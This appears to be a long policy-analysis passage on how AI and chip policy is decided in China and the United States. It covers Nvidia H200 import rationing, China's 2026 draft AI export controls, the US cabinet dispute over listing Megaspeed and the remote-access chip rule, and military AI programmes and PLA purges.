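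The cycle also doesn't settle the argument about fragmentation, since a united leadership that changed its mind as conditions changed would produce the same sequence by giving the lead to whichever body suited the conditions. The history of particular rules is better evidence of bargaining. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft on generative AI that would have made developers ensure the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which nobody could do. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version in July adopted many of the suggestions. Seven bodies signed it, with the NDRC second, and Singer and Sheehan note that signature order is one measure of influence in China, with consequences for budgets and careers. The NDRC also gained influence over the process, since new rules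 now had to be assessed for their effects on the economy and business confidence.

Authority over data shifted in a similar way in 2023, when the government created a National Data Administration under the NDRC to put data to economic use. The new agency took some power from the Cyberspace Administration. Its first director came from the Cyberspace Administration, and Sheehan suggests the appointment may have been a political compromise.

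Johnson (2025) instead describes a single mobilised system in *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*, a brief for the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington think tank. On 3 June 2025, 39 days after Xi's Politburo speech, the industry ministry met to turn the speech into a programme covering computing power, large models for industry, technical standards and safeguards against risk. Johnson argues that firms must now align with the Party's goals to get state support. Under a 2025 plan, for example, companies in major state projects have to contribute intellectual property to national pools. In this reading, foreign analysts should focus less on individual firms and more on how the Party directs the whole system.

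The speed of the ministry's response is evidence that instructions travel down the system. Its declared loyalty is much weaker evidence that it shares Xi's aims. The usual measure of such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a ministry that fully shares Xi's aims would present its programme as a response to his instructions 99 per cent of the time, and one with its own agenda would do so 95 per cent of the time. The ratio is then 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so the declaration should barely change anyone's mind. These percentages are invented, but both are high because few Chinese ministries would publicly credit their plans to anyone else.

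A plan's effect also depends on how it is carried out. Singer and Sheehan described AI+ in 2025 as closer to a rallying cry than a policy, because it did not yet assign tasks to ministries. Provinces interpreted it in their own ways. Liaoning, in the north-east, responded with a target of building an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027 around its existing heavy industry. The State Council's later plan put the NDRC in charge of implementation, which suggests that mobilisation can begin with a slogan before any agency is responsible for it.

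Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, offers a view between the two, "managed pluralism", in which the state supplies the energy, land, data centres and trained people, and firms and local governments compete using these resources. This fits the available evidence better than either pure theory. The leadership can change the direction of AI policy and which body leads it, as it did after ChatGPT, but the bodies below it still have considerable influence over the wording, strictness and timing of rules.

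### The Nvidia chips

China's handling of imported AI chips shows how little one body's position can reveal about what the country will do. In December 2025, President Trump allowed the American chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H200 processor to China. The H200 had been the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024, and Chinese firms badly needed computing power to train and run their models. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that they could not get it for months because Beijing deliberately restricted purchases. Yu describes informal guidance steering state-linked cloud companies and data centres away from Nvidia's products. In May 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the H200 had earned the company nothing in China and might never enter the country.

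According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), officials were concerned that a flood of American chips could take customers from the Chinese chip industry the government has spent years building, and that the chips might be a cybersecurity risk.

In July the position changed, and officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. Feng adds that the firms had to say why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Total purchases might stay below 200,000 chips, which is less than half the number of newer Nvidia processors that a single large data centre can use. Analysts cited by Feng called this a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

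James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200 chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences. According to James, the US government had licensed up to about 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

In September the industry ministry asked firms including ByteDance and Alibaba how many RTX Pro 5500s they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). This is another Nvidia chip, designed for professional workstations. Liu, in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, wrote that the government had signaled it could allow some purchases. Such a signal is weaker than the July permission, and the ministry's request for purchase plans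 is weaker than either.

An observer who followed only one body would have reached a confident and wrong forecast:

- **The foreign ministry.** Asked about the H200 in July, the spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China opposed the politicisation of technology and that its position on American chip exports had been consistent. That sounds as though the only obstacle was American, but since December the main one had been in Beijing.
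- **The Cyberspace Administration.** Its job is security, so an observer might have expected a complete ban on chips that could contain hidden weaknesses.
- **The NDRC.** It builds national computing networks and has to spread AI through the economy, which points towards buying as many chips as Washington would allow.
- **The industry ministry.** Its June 2025 programme followed Xi's calls for technological self-reliance, which suggests refusal. Its request in September 2026 suggests the opposite, though the same ministry was responsible for both.
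- **The companies.** Their shortage pointed to large orders, but they needed permission to place them.

None of these positions would have led anyone to expect a small ration with a written justification for each purchase. It looks like a compromise between ministries, but a single person with mixed aims could have chosen it too. Suppose that the ideal number of imported chips is zero for the sake of self-reliance and 400,000 for the sake of computing power, and that the cost of missing each target rises with the square of the distance from it. A leader who gives self-reliance a weight of *w* then chooses the number *q* that minimises

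*w* *q*² + (1 − *w*)(*q* − 400,000)²,

which is *q* = (1 − *w*) × 400,000. With *w* = 0.6, the leader allows 160,000 chips. If instead one ministry wanted none and another wanted 400,000, and they split the difference in proportion to their influence, 60 to 40, they would also settle on 160,000. The numbers are invented, but no observer could tell from the quota alone whether *w* measured a leader's priorities or a ministry's influence.

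The timing is weak evidence about who decides. The Straits Times, citing two unnamed people, reports that soaring demand for processors helped change the authorities' minds. A single decision-maker would respond to a worsening shortage this way, but so would a group of ministries if the shortage strengthened those that favoured imports. A change in the quota after a change of personnel, while the shortage stayed the same, would be stronger evidence.

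### The draft export controls of October 2026

While some officials were deciding which chip imports to allow, others were considering restrictions on exporting AI technology. In June and early July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which NDRC officials attended. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), participants discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones that anyone can download. Officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who can fund AI start-ups. They had not settled the scope of the limits, and it was unclear whether any would take effect.

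Officials feared, among other things, that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. In April the NDRC had already ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China. In May a group of Chinese legal scholars had proposed three tiers of control. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relays a separate press report from 21 July that the commerce ministry was still consulting AI and chip firms.

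The result was a draft revision of the list of technologies that China bans or restricts from export, which the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement (2026) covers 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries invited comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology has to register first. The requirement covers selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad and letting its owner come under foreign control.

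The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26 across all three fields. The banned group includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps find software vulnerabilities is only restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover models trained on the most sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

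The exceptions are wide. The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, Xie and Huang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue*. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad counts as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, website or programming interface does not. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which officials would issue more or less on application.

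Within a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that the first two companies had completed registration and obtained rights to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The wording suggests that registration may work as permission, although the announcement itself only describes a duty to supply information.

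The draft is milder than the ideas officials were discussing in July, which included limits on foreign access to advanced models, even open ones. By October, most ordinary access fell outside the controls and open release had a fast route. This resembles the softening of the generative AI rules in 2023, but the evidence for bargaining is weaker because nobody outside the process has seen an earlier text. Officials may have wanted the stricter limits and lost the argument, or they may have raised them only to hear the companies' objections. In a question-and-answer session published by the news site ifeng as *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (2026), the spokesperson said that the two ministries and the relevant regulators had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and the main companies beforehand, which is consistent with either explanation.

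The signatures don't establish which ministries mattered most either. The commerce and science ministries signed the list as a matter of routine, since Chinese law has the trade authority write it with other departments and these two ministries have revised it several times since 2001. The Cyberspace Administration and the NDRC did not sign. An observer who ranked the ministries by signature would conclude that the science ministry mattered more than the NDRC, although NDRC officials had taken part in the meetings that came before the draft.

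### Division or division of labour?

Officials disagree over goals if they would still want different things after agreeing on the facts; otherwise, they disagree over means. Much of the argument over Nvidia's chips appears to be about means. An official worried about computing power and one worried about self-reliance could both support buying Chinese chips if they were as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's. They disagree about how soon Chinese chips will reach that point and how much imports would delay it.

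The tension between control and growth is more fundamental because it is about goals, though it is partly about means as well. In the 2023 debate, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan used a phrase common in Party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." An official can use that argument to defend looser rules without giving up the Party's aim of control. But even if everyone agreed that a rule would halve the number of politically embarrassing answers from chatbots and slow the industry by a year, an official at the Cyberspace Administration might support it and one at the NDRC might oppose it. Testing the chatbots would not resolve this disagreement, because the officials value the same result differently.

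Differences in what ministries emphasise publicly are very weak evidence of either kind of disagreement, since ministries with different jobs talk about different things even when they work from an agreed plan. If they are dividing the labour, their actions should fit together, with each body doing its own part on a common timetable and not undoing the others' work. The October draft mostly fits this pattern. The commerce ministry handled exports, the science ministry helped define the technologies, and other regulators advised on their industries.

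Conflicting orders from different ministries would be harder to explain as teamwork. If one ministry told ByteDance to order a chip in the same month that another told it not to, either coordination had failed or the ministries disagreed. The Nvidia reports describe a restriction followed by a partial opening, which a united government could also have produced. Stronger evidence of division would be a body that kept obstructing a policy after Xi had clearly ruled on it, but none of the AI cases includes a documented example. The closest case followed the Party leadership's call in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy then competed for control of a new national safety body, though officials can do that while agreeing entirely about what the body should do.

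For an outsider, the most practical evidence is how a text changes between its draft and final versions, because both are public. The best case so far is the generative AI rules, where one agency's strict draft drew published objections and six other bodies joined it in signing a softer final version. The export list will be another case once its final text is out. If the final list limits access through apps and programming interfaces, the restrictions discussed in July had more support than the October draft suggested. If the ministries change only technical thresholds, the consultation probably served its stated purpose.

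## Who decides AI policy in the United States

The president has more power over AI policy than anyone else in Washington, but he uses it mostly through departments that write the rules, grant licences and decide when to publish. Much can happen between a president's decision and a department's act, as shown by a quarrel over chip exports in Donald Trump's cabinet that became public in November 2026. Officials leaked accounts of private meetings and criticised one another on television. Chinese analysts therefore have far more testimony about Washington than American analysts have about Beijing, although much of it comes from people trying to damage a rival.

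### Who can start, block or delay

The table covers the civilian bodies that matter most for AI and China. Two rows mention the Entity List, a list of foreign companies that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence.

| Body | What it can start | What it can block or delay | Main limit on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Export curbs, sanctions, talks and political promises | Any department's rule; bills, by veto | Others have to carry out the orders |
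| National Security Council | Reviews across departments; draft decisions for the president | Proposals it keeps off the agenda | Cannot issue rules or licences |
| Treasury | Financial sanctions; limits on American investment in Chinese AI | Foreign purchases of American firms, through a committee it chairs | Export rules belong to Commerce |
| Commerce | Export rules, licences and Entity List additions | The same things, by leaving the paperwork unfinished | The president can overrule or dismiss the secretary |
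| State | Talks with Beijing; visa limits | A company's removal from the Entity List | Needs Commerce to publish export rules |
| White House science office | Strategy papers; research priorities | Very little | Advises, and cannot regulate firms |
| Congress | Laws, budgets, investigations | Spending; treaties and senior appointments, in the Senate | Needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto |
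| Courts | Nothing until someone sues | Orders and rules that lack a legal basis | Have little say over export controls |
| States | Their own AI laws | Data centres, through land and power permits | Federal law can override theirs |

The National Security Council's influence depends on the president's attention and on who runs it, though it looks powerful on an organization chart because the main departments all attend. Marco Rubio is both national security adviser and secretary of state, so a forecaster who treats the Council and the State Department as independent counts his influence twice.

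Courts have less power over chip export controls than over most regulation. When Congress rewrote the export law in 2018, it exempted export controls from most of the usual procedures for challenging an agency's rules. Constitutional claims are still possible. Mollman (2026), in *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*, reports that two Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, call the government's cut of Nvidia's H200 sales to China "an unconstitutional export tax". The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a court can rule only if someone harmed by the payment sues, and Nvidia may not sue because it wanted the sales. An order to halt a domestic AI training run would be easier to challenge. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

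States have no power over exports, but they can slow things that Washington wants to speed up. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump tried again in December with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) reports that developers now face a more fractured landscape than ever. A Chinese analyst who writes that "the United States intends to build as fast as it can" is describing the White House and the firms, but not the people who issue building permits.

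### Three approvals

The chip dispute grew out of Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow the H200 sales. A little over five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, wrote that decision into a regulation. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips.

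Restrictions took much longer. Chinese firms could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent computing power from data centres abroad that had them. American officials also suspected that some foreign buyers were passing chips on to China. They were most worried about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of advanced Nvidia chips since June 2024. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. White House and intelligence officials had wanted the Commerce Department to act against the company since the autumn of 2025, according to the Axios article *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). In May 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, received an intelligence memo about Megaspeed; Rubio had overseen the memo.

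A second Axios story the same day, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), reported that Trump had approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November. Its six senior sources had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. Commerce did not act after either of the first two approvals.

On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Lutnick met Rubio, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the defence secretary Pete Hegseth and the trade representative Jamieson Greer in the White House Situation Room. Bessent asked why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and the others sided with him. Lutnick seemed to agree, then muttered that he needed to check with the president. Somebody proposed doing that the same day.

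At about five o'clock the group went to the Oval Office. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the curbs. Lutnick warned that they would start a trade war with China, and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. "Let's get it done," Trump said. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to come back with some options. The others told him that the president had decided and that Lutnick's job was to carry out the decision, but six days later nothing had happened.

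A Commerce Department spokesperson denied the reported exchange between Bessent and Lutnick, saying they "had no such conversation". She did not immediately comment on the other allegations, including the three approvals.

Most of the sources seem to have wanted curbs, and people who wanted curbs would have described Lutnick as defiant whether he was disobeying Trump or persuading him. Other evidence does not depend on them. Anyone could check in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, that Commerce had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025. On 13 November Bessent said on television that Treasury, State, the trade representative and "War" (the administration's name for the Defense Department) had for months favoured listing Megaspeed, but that "Commerce has the pen".

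It is much less certain that Lutnick was defying the president. One official told Axios that Lutnick had earlier met Trump privately to change his mind about the curbs, and he may have succeeded. The administration had also held off listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other firms, partly because it feared raising tensions with Beijing, according to a June Reuters report that Mollman cites. Trump valued the trade truce and seems to have accepted a year without a single listing. Krasner's point about the power of dismissal applies here, because Trump could have dismissed Lutnick at any point. When Reuters reported on 12 November that senior officials were discussing doing so, a White House official said Trump had "complete confidence" in Lutnick.

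Either way, an analyst who heard in May that the president had approved the curbs and forecast a rule within a month would have been wrong. The same forecast would also have been wrong in August, but right in November. A leader's decision is not yet an act, because officials can still obstruct it or persuade the leader to drop it. For export controls, the act is a rule published in the Federal Register with an effective date.

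### The rule on remote access

BIS filed the document, an interim final rule, on 16 November, eleven days after the Oval Office meeting. Such rules take effect before the public has commented on them. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Departments rarely distance themselves from their own rules in this way. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, said in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) that the wording suggested the Treasury and the council had "dragged" Commerce over the finish line.

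The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* complicates the reading that Commerce simply refused to act. Before the release, two people familiar with the process said that Commerce was finishing such a rule, which could help it answer its critics. Commerce may have had a draft that the Treasury rewrote, or it may have wanted Beijing and the chip industry to know whom to blame.

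*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises the rule's main provisions. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

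"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between them.

The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet certain conditions. It took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

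On the morning of 16 November, hours after the announcement, Trump told reporters as he left for Asia that he understood "both sides". One view, he said, was that you don't want to insult China, and the other was to "do what you have to do". "You can't say either is wrong or right," he added. He also said he would make a decision, although his government had just announced one. He may have meant a decision about Megaspeed, which was still not on the Entity List, or he may have wanted to keep his options open before meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen three days later.

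Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November, four days after that meeting. Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the listing bars the company from American semiconductors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS will by default refuse licence applications for Megaspeed and for six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not state that any had occurred.

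### Who holds the pen

On paper, Commerce shares decisions about the Entity List with State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the export regulations, a committee of officials from these departments adds a company by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote.

Bessent named four bodies that wanted Megaspeed listed, but one of them, the trade representative, has no seat on the committee that votes on listings. State and Defense had two of the four votes, one short of a majority. If the Treasury took part, there would have been three votes out of five for listing. None of the press accounts reports what the Energy Department wanted or whether the committee ever voted. The cabinet majority against Lutnick may therefore never have become a majority on the committee.

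Commerce leads the committee, publishes its decisions, and gathers much of the evidence through its own investigators. The New York Times reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, had stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. When other officials raised Megaspeed at deputies' meetings, Kessler replied that it was "a decision for the secretary", according to Curi and Caputo. The Treasury and the Council eventually bypassed Commerce by writing the remote-access rule themselves, but they still needed Commerce to issue it.

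Commerce has kept much of its influence since then. BIS will review the licence applications, answer questions about which data centres count as linked, and consider the public comments that arrive by 19 January 2027. It could enforce the rule strictly or barely at all. The same filing shows how much enforcement can differ from the text. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, but did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. For those eighteen months, an analyst who read only the regulations would have described a policy that BIS was not enforcing.

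Once a company is on the list, though, any one member of the committee can keep it there. Lutnick could therefore delay Megaspeed's listing but cannot undo it alone. A forecast of American policy should give more weight to Commerce's reluctance before a listing and to State's and Defense's firmness afterwards.

### Hawks on one issue

Press accounts of the dispute describe Bessent as the hawk and Lutnick as the dove. Trump encouraged this on 16 November by saying that one adviser wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup". But Bessent, who backed the curbs, also led the American side of the talks with China on AI. Labelling him a hawk because of the curbs, or a dove because of the talks, may therefore lead to wrong predictions about how he will act.

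An official can consistently want China to have fewer advanced chips and want a way to reach Beijing after an AI accident. He may even think the curbs will make Beijing more willing to talk. Lutnick reportedly objected only that the curbs would start a trade war. That is a prediction about China's response, and an official who made it might still care a great deal about American leadership in AI. Musk supported the curbs even though his car company, Tesla, has a large factory in Shanghai and would suffer in a trade war.

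The sides change again over Taiwan. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* reports that in May Trump called a pending $14 billion arms package for the island a "very good negotiating chip", while in June Rubio insisted that the sales were not up for negotiation. Rubio and Bessent's agreement about Megaspeed is little evidence of whether they agree on Taiwan. An analyst does better to record each official's position on a particular act, such as "favours licences for data centres that serve Chinese firms", than to sort the cabinet into two camps and base forecasts on them.

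### What the midterms changed

The elections of 3 November gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Republicans still run the committees until then, and the president's powers are unchanged. The main change is that the president's critics will be able to demand more from his administration. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons have asked the administration to preserve its documents on Nvidia's exports to China. Warren is set to chair the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, and will be able to call hearings and, with enough support on the committee, compel testimony. If Trump replaced Lutnick, a Democratic Senate would also vote on the successor.

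The defeat of the president's party will probably harden US policy towards China on chips, though a Chinese reader might expect it to soften policy. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told China Money Network, a business news site, that Democrats were signalling a push for strict controls on advanced chips, and that Beijing sensed "a storm coming".

Many Republicans want the same. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Lutnick to keep CXMT out of the American market. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the remote-access rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced chips were not for sale to "our foremost enemy". He said this on the same day that Trump spoke of a "very good relationship". Not every Republican joined in. Representative Brian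 Mast expressed confidence in Lutnick, though he also called for an investigation of how Lutnick's department approves exports.

Bipartisan support does not guarantee that a bill becomes law. In 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, but negotiators dropped the clause from the final version. The president can also veto a bill. Congress is therefore more likely to affect chip policy in early 2027 by making delay embarrassing than by writing the rules.

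The election may already have had an effect. The Situation Room meeting came two days after the vote, and Morrison Foerster notes that people were predicting intense oversight when BIS filed the rule. But the espionage allegations about Megaspeed broke in the same weeks and led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign on 12 November. This evidence is not enough to separate the effect of the election from that of the scandal.

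### How Beijing read the split

In public, Beijing treated the United States as one actor. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who condemned the rule on 17 November and promised "necessary steps" to protect Chinese interests. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day, but only if "the US side" persisted. Neither ministry mentioned the cabinet quarrel over China policy, which American newspapers had covered widely. Political Wire's *Trump Divide On China Policy Breaks Into Public View* (2026) quotes the New York Times describing an administration "openly divided" over how hard to press China, so Chinese officials almost certainly knew about the dispute.

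China's commerce ministry complained that the rule departed from the consensus between the two heads of state. The ministry could have been telling Trump that his officials had broken his word, but Chinese ministries often appeal to what the leaders have agreed, and this one would probably have done so even if it thought Trump had ordered every detail of the rule.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing believed divisions inside the administration had driven the latest curbs, which gave them a reason to preserve the relationship with Trump personally. "Trump is Xi's best option," she said, adding that Xi's team should "negotiate night and day" with the friendly parts of the administration before the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. She is an outside observer, so this is second-hand evidence of what Chinese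 officials think.

Xi's behaviour in Shenzhen fits her account. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Xi would have had reasons to be warm towards a US president even if the US government had been united, since the trade truce was due to run out on 10 January.

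Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, considered the two men much less important. He called the meeting their friendliest of 2026, but said that it would not alter America's fundamental choice of strategic competition and that China should not have "excessive illusions" about summits. Wang Jisi of Peking University and two colleagues had made a similar argument in *Foreign Affairs* before the 2024 election. They sorted American strategists into camps with different views of China, but expected strategic competition to continue whether Trump or Kamala Harris won. Xi went further than either scholar in 2023, when he accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China.

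Two administrations have tightened chip controls since October 2022, which gives some support to the idea of a single policy. The main evidence against it is Trump's permission to sell the H200. Someone who believes in containment can answer that selling older chips keeps China dependent on American technology, and Caputo and Curi report that Huang used nearly that argument to persuade Trump and Lutnick. But if both a ban and a sale count as containment, the theory cannot be used to predict which will come next. To predict that, a Chinese analyst has to know who is drafting the next rule and whether the president is paying attention.

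Relying on Trump personally also has limits for Beijing. He can tell Commerce to grant licences, hold back a listing or enforce a rule less strictly, and the year without listings suggests that his wish for good relations benefited Beijing. But he let the remote-access rule go ahead three days before he met Xi, and Commerce listed Megaspeed almost as soon as he left. He cannot stop a bill that two-thirds of each house supports, and his term ends in January 2029.

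Americans trying to predict China's reaction faced the same problem. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, told Waldvogel and colleagues that he doubted Beijing would react strongly to the rule, because the more influential people there wanted to wean the country off Nvidia's chips anyway. If he is right, some Chinese officials had reason to welcome the rule, even though government spokesmen condemned it.

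## Militaries and security services

The disputes over Nvidia's chips left public evidence because officials leaked, companies lobbied and ministries published drafts. Armed forces and intelligence agencies leave much less. They also differ from civilian departments in ways that make their plans a poor guide to their governments' intentions.

Military planners are supposed to assume the worst, so they may plan how to blind a rival's satellites even if no leader wants a war. Such a plan is weak evidence of what the country intends, but it can still shape what a leader does. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, according to Michael Swaine, a specialist in Chinese security policy, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) proposed an existing plan for exercises and missile firings. China's leaders accepted it, and reportedly nobody re-examined it as the crisis went on.

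Soldiers and spies also act under standing authority, meaning permission that a leader gives in advance for a whole class of actions. In 2018 President Trump let the defence secretary approve many offensive cyber operations without asking the White House each time. In 1987 China's leaders sent a naval force to occupy reefs in the South China Sea, with instructions to act only in defence. According to one account that Swaine cites, the 1988 clash with Vietnam began when the commander on the scene gave an order without higher approval. Beijing had apparently not decided to fight over the reefs. AI that shortens the time between finding a target and firing at it gives both governments a reason to grant more standing authority.

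### What the two armed forces want from AI

PLA doctrine divides modernisation into mechanisation (better machines), "informatization" (networks and data) and "intelligentization" (AI). In "intelligentized" warfare, the PLA would use AI to find the weak points in an enemy's sensors, communications and command posts, and strike them before the enemy could react. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) adds that the PLA sees weaknesses in its own officers and hopes software that advises commanders will make up for them.

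Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others sought software to predict social unrest from news and social media, track American ships and submarines, or make and detect deepfakes. Most offered little money and wanted results within three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The requests are good evidence of what interests PLA units, but they include no classified purchases or major weapons, so they reveal little about what the units could use in a war. The PLA is also adopting commercial Chinese language models, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access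 to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

The Pentagon states its aims more openly. On 9 January 2026 it issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, says they direct the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force through seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of these, Agent Network, is developing AI agents to help plan campaigns and manage battles. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils AI Acceleration Strategy*. The strategy also sets an "AI Model Parity" requirement, under which the forces should get the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* points out that programme managers have to meet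 this demand for speed while obeying binding provisions in the 2026 defence act.

The best-known American system, Maven, began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone footage. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, now describes the Maven Smart System as a platform that combines sensor data to detect objects in real time. Commanders also use it to help select targets. Many of the PLA's requests for bids are for similar systems, but Maven is already in service, whereas a request may lead to nothing. Comparing Hegseth's memorandum with a PLA unit's six-month trial means comparing a minister's orders with an experiment that Xi Jinping probably doesn't know about.

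### Purges in the Chinese high command

Xi has removed most of the officers at the top of the PLA. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who headed its Joint Staff Department. Zhang lost his seat on the commission in August, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) says that the Politburo approved the commission's reports on both cases on 21 September, and that the Party and the military expelled the two men. The charges included disloyalty and corruption. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) describes Zhang as a close ally of Xi. On 29 October the Party expelled 33 people. Mann's *China's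 Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) reports that the purge has left only two of the commission's seven seats filled, including Xi's own.

Xi controls the army completely by Krasner's test, which is whether a leader can dismiss his subordinates. But a leader also has to know what his forces are doing. Michael Swaine found that under Hu Jintao, coordination between soldiers and civilians depended heavily on the leader's relationship with the Central Military Commission's two uniformed vice-chairmen. At most one of those posts is now filled. Frightened officers may ask permission more often or hide more mistakes, and outsiders cannot tell which effect is stronger. The charges are not evidence of a dispute over AI.

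### The intelligence and security services

China's Ministry of State Security regularly uses social media to warn about AI. In August 2025 it warned about "data poisoning", in which someone slips false material into the data a model learns from. It has also told officials not to enter secrets into chatbots. The ministry's job is to look for threats, so its warnings are better evidence of how it wants Chinese people to behave than of what Xi thinks about AI.

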